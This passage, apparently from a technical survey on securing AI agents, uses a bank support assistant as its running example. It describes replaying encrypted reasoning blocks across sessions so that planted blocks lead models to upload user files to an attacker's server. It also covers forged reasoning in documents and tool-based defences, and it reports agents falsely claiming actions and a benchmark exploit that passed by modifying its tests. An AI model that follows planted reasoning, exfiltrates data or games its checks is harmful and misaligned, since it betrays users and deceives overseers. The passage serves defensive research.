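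OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce his report. He then sent his test scripts, but too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation.

In August, Panfilov and colleagues published a much more serious version. Reasoning blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still worked when moved to another session, another user or, to varying degrees, another model. Every Gemini model they tested accepted reasoning from every other Gemini model. The same was true of the Claude models, except that only Fable 5 accepted Fable 5's blocks. The GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from earlier generations, but the earlier models did not accept blocks from GPT-5.6.

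This let the researchers recover hidden reasoning, including reasoning from other people's sessions. They collected 6,708 agent sessions that users had published, containing 315,320 encrypted blocks. In 4.9% of the sessions, the recovered reasoning contained at least one sensitive item. Genuine user sessions yielded 62 API keys and 33 passwords. The users could not have removed these secrets before publishing because they could not read the encrypted blocks.

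The encryption also hid planted instructions from users and monitors reading the visible conversation. In one demonstration, GPT-5.6 Sol received a block that o4-mini had written about backing up presentations to an outside address. When asked for an unrelated script to edit a presentation, GPT-5.6 Sol added code that uploaded the file to the attacker's server. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 continued a long research run containing a planted block and uploaded its notes after every change. These are single demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

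All the providers acknowledged the report. Panfilov and colleagues could not repeat the attacks afterwards and credit the providers' mitigations. But the attacks could have stopped working for several reasons, so their failure alone does not show that blocks are now tied to their sessions.

A related problem appeared in October. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports Xint's finding that a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process let researchers move reasoning traces between models. The report concerns the risk that rivals could copy a model's abilities more cheaply, but this kind of transfer could also be a way to plant false premises if the receiving model treats the moved text as its own reasoning.

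### A genuine tag on a false claim

In the hidden injections, a provider's model wrote each block on a subject the attacker had chosen, and nobody forged a tag. A valid tag shows that a model produced the text and, if the tag covers the context, that it did so in this conversation, but it does not show that the text is true.

At the bank, the assistant might read the letter claiming that the customer passed the identity check and repeat the claim in its reasoning, which the provider would then sign. Every detail the tag covers would be correct, even though no check took place.

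Signing the trace also doesn't stop forged reasoning in a document, in scratchpad notes or in a customer's chat messages, because this text can mislead the model without entering the protected trace.

The bank's own software could still let in a real reasoning block by mistake. Green warns developers of chat applications not to let users insert structured data into the request, since an attacker could use it to add a reasoning block from another session. The support software should put everything the customer types into a plain text field.

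### Removing tags and detecting style

Converting untrusted text into tokens with the special role markers switched off is better than deleting known role tags, because deletion misses altered versions of the tags. Text that looks like a marker is then treated as ordinary characters, and a legitimate document about chat formats remains readable.

How much a filter is likely to help depends on the model, since imitation tags helped the attacks in Illendula and colleagues' tests much more on some models than on others. Those tests don't measure how well a filter would work against an attacker who knows about it.

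A detector could look for the style of reasoning instead, for example with Ye and colleagues' role probe. However, forged reasoning is probably rare in ordinary documents, so even a detector with a low false alarm rate could flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 of a million documents contain forged reasoning, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 forgeries and 9,999 harmless documents, or about 111 false alarms for each forgery caught. A bank could perhaps accept this if a flag only led to another check, but not if it blocked the document.

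The harness could also rewrite every document in plain prose before the model reads it. Ye and colleagues' rewriting experiment suggests that this would stop most forged reasoning, though they used rewriting to study the cause of the attack, not as a defence. Rewriting would add a model call and might introduce errors. A faithful rewrite would also keep the document's claims, including the statement that the customer has passed the check.

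### Roles that text cannot imitate

Role embeddings put the source of each token into the model's input without using text. A language model turns each token w into a list of numbers e(w), called its embedding. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list that depends on the token's role r:

x = e(w) + s(r).

The harness sets r, so a document's author cannot change it by writing a tag or imitating a style. Zverev and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, leave the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotate those of data:

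x = R e(w),

where R is a fixed rotation. The same word therefore starts from a different representation when it appears in data.

Wu and colleagues report that their method increased average accuracy under attack by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. It also improved ordinary instruction-following by up to 4.1%. Zverev and colleagues found that their method better separated instructions from data without making the model less useful. Both methods require training the model to use the new input, so a bank cannot add them to a hosted model.

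These studies tested injected instructions, not forged reasoning. Role embeddings address the cause that Ye and colleagues propose, but in later layers, reasoning-like text in a document could still have the same influence as real reasoning. They also don't help when the harness assigns the wrong role. If the bank's software loads a stored note as the assistant's own, the note will get the assistant's role embedding.

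### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which protects the agent without making the model better at recognising sources. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted documents. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and applies security rules before each tool call.

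Forged reasoning in a letter never reaches the model that writes the program, so it cannot remove a step from the plan. But with this protection, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, while an undefended system solved 84%.

CaMeL trusts the user, but until the bank checks identity, the person in the chat may be an impostor. Forged reasoning typed into the request would reach the model that writes the program. Even a sound program can produce the wrong result if it receives a false value. If the program shows the balance whenever "verified" is true, and the second model takes that value from the letter, the program runs as written and reveals the balance.

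A security rule can block false claims of verification by accepting "verified" only from the tool that checks the one-time code. The rule works because the software tracks where the value came from, so it does not depend on either model's judgment.

### Requiring a record before the action

The bank can enforce the same rule without the rest of CaMeL. The tool that checks the one-time code writes an entry in a log whenever a customer enters a code. The tool that displays account data reads the log and refuses to run without a suitable entry. For customer c in session s, it allows access only if the log contains an entry r with

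r.tool = code checker, r.customer = c, r.session = s, r.result = pass and now − r.time ≤ T,

where T is the longest time that a check remains valid. The assistant can ask the code checker to run, but it cannot write the entry itself.

Suppose the assistant saved the letter's false claim as a note on Monday, and someone asks for the balance on Thursday. The assistant relies on the note and calls the account tool, which rejects the call because the log has no passing entry for this session. The assistant then sends a code to the registered phone. An impostor cannot read the code back, so the log never gets a passing entry and the balance stays hidden.

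A real customer enters the right code at 10:03, and the account tool shows the balance. When the customer asks for recent transactions at 10:06, the record of that check is still there, so the assistant doesn't have to send another code. The harness can therefore treat true and false notes differently even if their wording is identical. Fei and colleagues' limit on detecting forgeries does not apply, because the decision does not depend on the text.

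The record is also cheap to use. In the earlier example, accepting a false note cost 100, sending a code cost 2 and reading the log cost 0.1. If 1% of notes are false and every true one has a matching entry, the average cost of this rule is

0.1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.12.

Accepting every note costs 1 on average, and sending a code every time costs 2.

The code checker must also take the phone number from the bank's customer record. If it accepted a number from the assistant, an attacker could plant their own number and receive the code. The attacker would then pass the check, and the log would correctly record that pass even though nobody had verified the customer's identity.

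The rule protects only data the assistant has to fetch with a tool. In Illendula and colleagues' database test, the customer records were already in the system prompt, so the model could read them without calling a tool. A bank that wants this protection has to keep account data out of the assistant's context until the check succeeds.

### A missing record in Veritas

The identity-verification case in *Veritas* shows why the record must take priority over the conversation. A simulated customer asks whether her spending qualifies her for a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent must verify her identity, examine her transactions, tell her she qualifies and leave her application for another card in the database.

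The researchers made a second version of a successful run by deleting the call that logged the identity check and the reply to that call. They left everything else the same, including the date of birth and address the customer had given. They then graded both versions with two programs written by the same language model. Only one of the programs followed Veritas's rules, which give the database priority whenever it can settle a question.

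| Run | Official result | Grader without the rules | Veritas grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Logging call removed | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Empty run | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The grader without the rules accepted the conversation in place of a database entry, and an attacker can easily produce such a conversation. But the customer in the altered run supplied the details, so the agent may have compared them with her record without logging the result. Rejecting the run is right if the bank requires a log entry, but a missing entry does not prove that the agent never compared them.

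The entry would also be weaker evidence than the one in the bank example, because in this task the agent makes the call that logs the verification. An agent that believed a false note might log a check that never happened. When the code checker writes the entry, the agent's belief doesn't affect it.

The broader results provide only modest support for putting the database first. The study measured how well graders agreed with the official results using Cohen's kappa,

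κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Missing verdicts counted as errors. On 58 customer-service tasks, Veritas scored 0.787, and the best of seven systems without its rules scored 0.726. Removing the part that contains the database rule also lowered Veritas's score to 0.726. Two runs of another system with identical settings differed by as much as 0.083, so chance could explain either gap.

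Veritas graders also tended to be too strict. On a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. If a similar program decided whether the bank's customers could see their accounts, many real customers might have to verify themselves again. A rule that looks for one specific log entry should make far fewer such errors, but the study's programs graded finished runs, so it did not test such a rule before an action.

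### Checking false claims against the trace

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested a more flexible system called Sauron, which also grades finished runs. One model searches the record of an agent's run and the final state of its environment, then submits claims about what it has found. Each claim has the form

a = (x, t, ℓ),

where x is the claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is its location. Software retrieves whatever is at ℓ. If the claim is exact, such as a stored value or the presence of a tool call, the software can compare it directly. For other claims, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited material and decides whether the material fully supports it.

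Sauron checks every recorded tool call to establish that an agent never called a named tool. It does not treat an unsuccessful search as proof, because the search may have covered only part of the record. For the bank's note, this would mean checking the session's entire log for the code checker.

Sanayei and colleagues created 637 pairs of runs, each with a faulty version and a clean control, covering 13 kinds of fault. For one kind, they added a claim to the agent's final answer that it had done something it never did, while the control contained a claim supported by a successful tool call. For another, both versions contained a statement that the agent had sent nothing outside, but the faulty version also contained a record of the agent sending a message outside.

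The researchers compared Sauron with several other graders, including Gandalf, which can inspect the final environment, and Autorubric, which reads only text. They tested each of these two with and without the full trace of the agent's messages and tool calls.

| Grader | Faulty runs judged correctly | Clean runs misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf, no trace | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, with trace | 74% | 7% |
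| Autorubric, no trace | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, with trace | 84% | 13% |

The researchers also scored the graders on each kind of fault by subtracting the share of clean runs misjudged from the share of faulty runs judged correctly. Sauron scored at least 0.90 on 12 of the 13 kinds, including both kinds of false claim, and 0.69 on the other, actions in the wrong order. The other two graders improved greatly when they could see the trace. Even then, when the agent's claims conflicted with the final state of the environment, they misjudged clean runs more often than they caught faulty ones.

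A separate test on 860 decisions measured what each part of Sauron contributed. Removing access to the trace lowered its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 0.15 from 0.96. Turning off the check on individual claims lowered it by only 0.03 and reduced the cost by 40%. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from access to the trace, although the claim check could matter more against an attacker who writes text to mislead the grader.

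The study did not include such an attacker. The researchers created the faults with fixed templates, and all the runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, working as a personal assistant. They acknowledge that text an agent leaves in its record could still mislead the parts of Sauron that use a model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron averaged 30 seconds and $0.21 per decision. That may be acceptable for reviewing a finished run, but it is slow for a customer waiting for a balance, and looking up one log entry needs no model call.

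### Missing, stale and false records

Some real checks leave no record. A branch employee may recognise a customer, or an older telephone system may verify callers without writing to the shared log. The safe response is to treat these customers as unverified and send a code, which takes extra time.

In the earlier example, let u be the share of true notes without an entry. The average cost becomes

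0.1 + 2(0.01 + 0.99u).

With u = 0.2, this cost is about 0.52, still less than the cost of accepting every note. The two costs are equal when u is about 0.44. That calculation assumes no planted notes. If there are some, accepting every note costs more, so the bank can tolerate more missing entries.

Employees can enter their checks under their own login, so that the record shows who was responsible. A judgement in a model's reasoning, such as whether a request seems suspicious, is harder to record. The harness can log that the model considered the question, but that entry is only the model's claim. For these judgements, the bank needs a second reviewer or a stricter rule on the action.

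A record can also become stale. Someone may pass the check at 10:00 and leave a shared computer unlocked, and a different person may ask for the balance at 10:40. Suppose there is a chance h in each minute that somebody else takes over. For short periods, the chance after t minutes is about ht. If a wrongful disclosure costs L and a new code costs c, the bank should ask for another code when

htL > c.

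With h = 0.001, L = 100 and c = 2, a check remains worth accepting for 20 minutes. If the loss L is 1,000, it remains worth accepting for only 2 minutes. The takeover rate h is invented, but the calculation shows why a large transfer should require a more recent check than a balance inquiry. Some events, such as a change of registered phone number, should cancel a record immediately.

The last problem is a compromised tool. If an attacker controls the code checker, or the assistant can edit the log, a false entry will open the account as a true one would. Veritas cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and the graders accepted the results.

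The log therefore has to be somewhere the assistant cannot write, even if the assistant can run its own programs. The code checker can also attach an authentication tag to each entry, covering the customer, session, result and time, using a key that the assistant cannot read. A valid tag would still prove only that the entry came from the checker. But the bank can program the checker to write a passing entry only after a customer has entered the right code, whereas a language model can write that a customer is verified at any time. The tag gives no protection if the checker is compromised, so for large transfers the bank would need a second check from a separate system.
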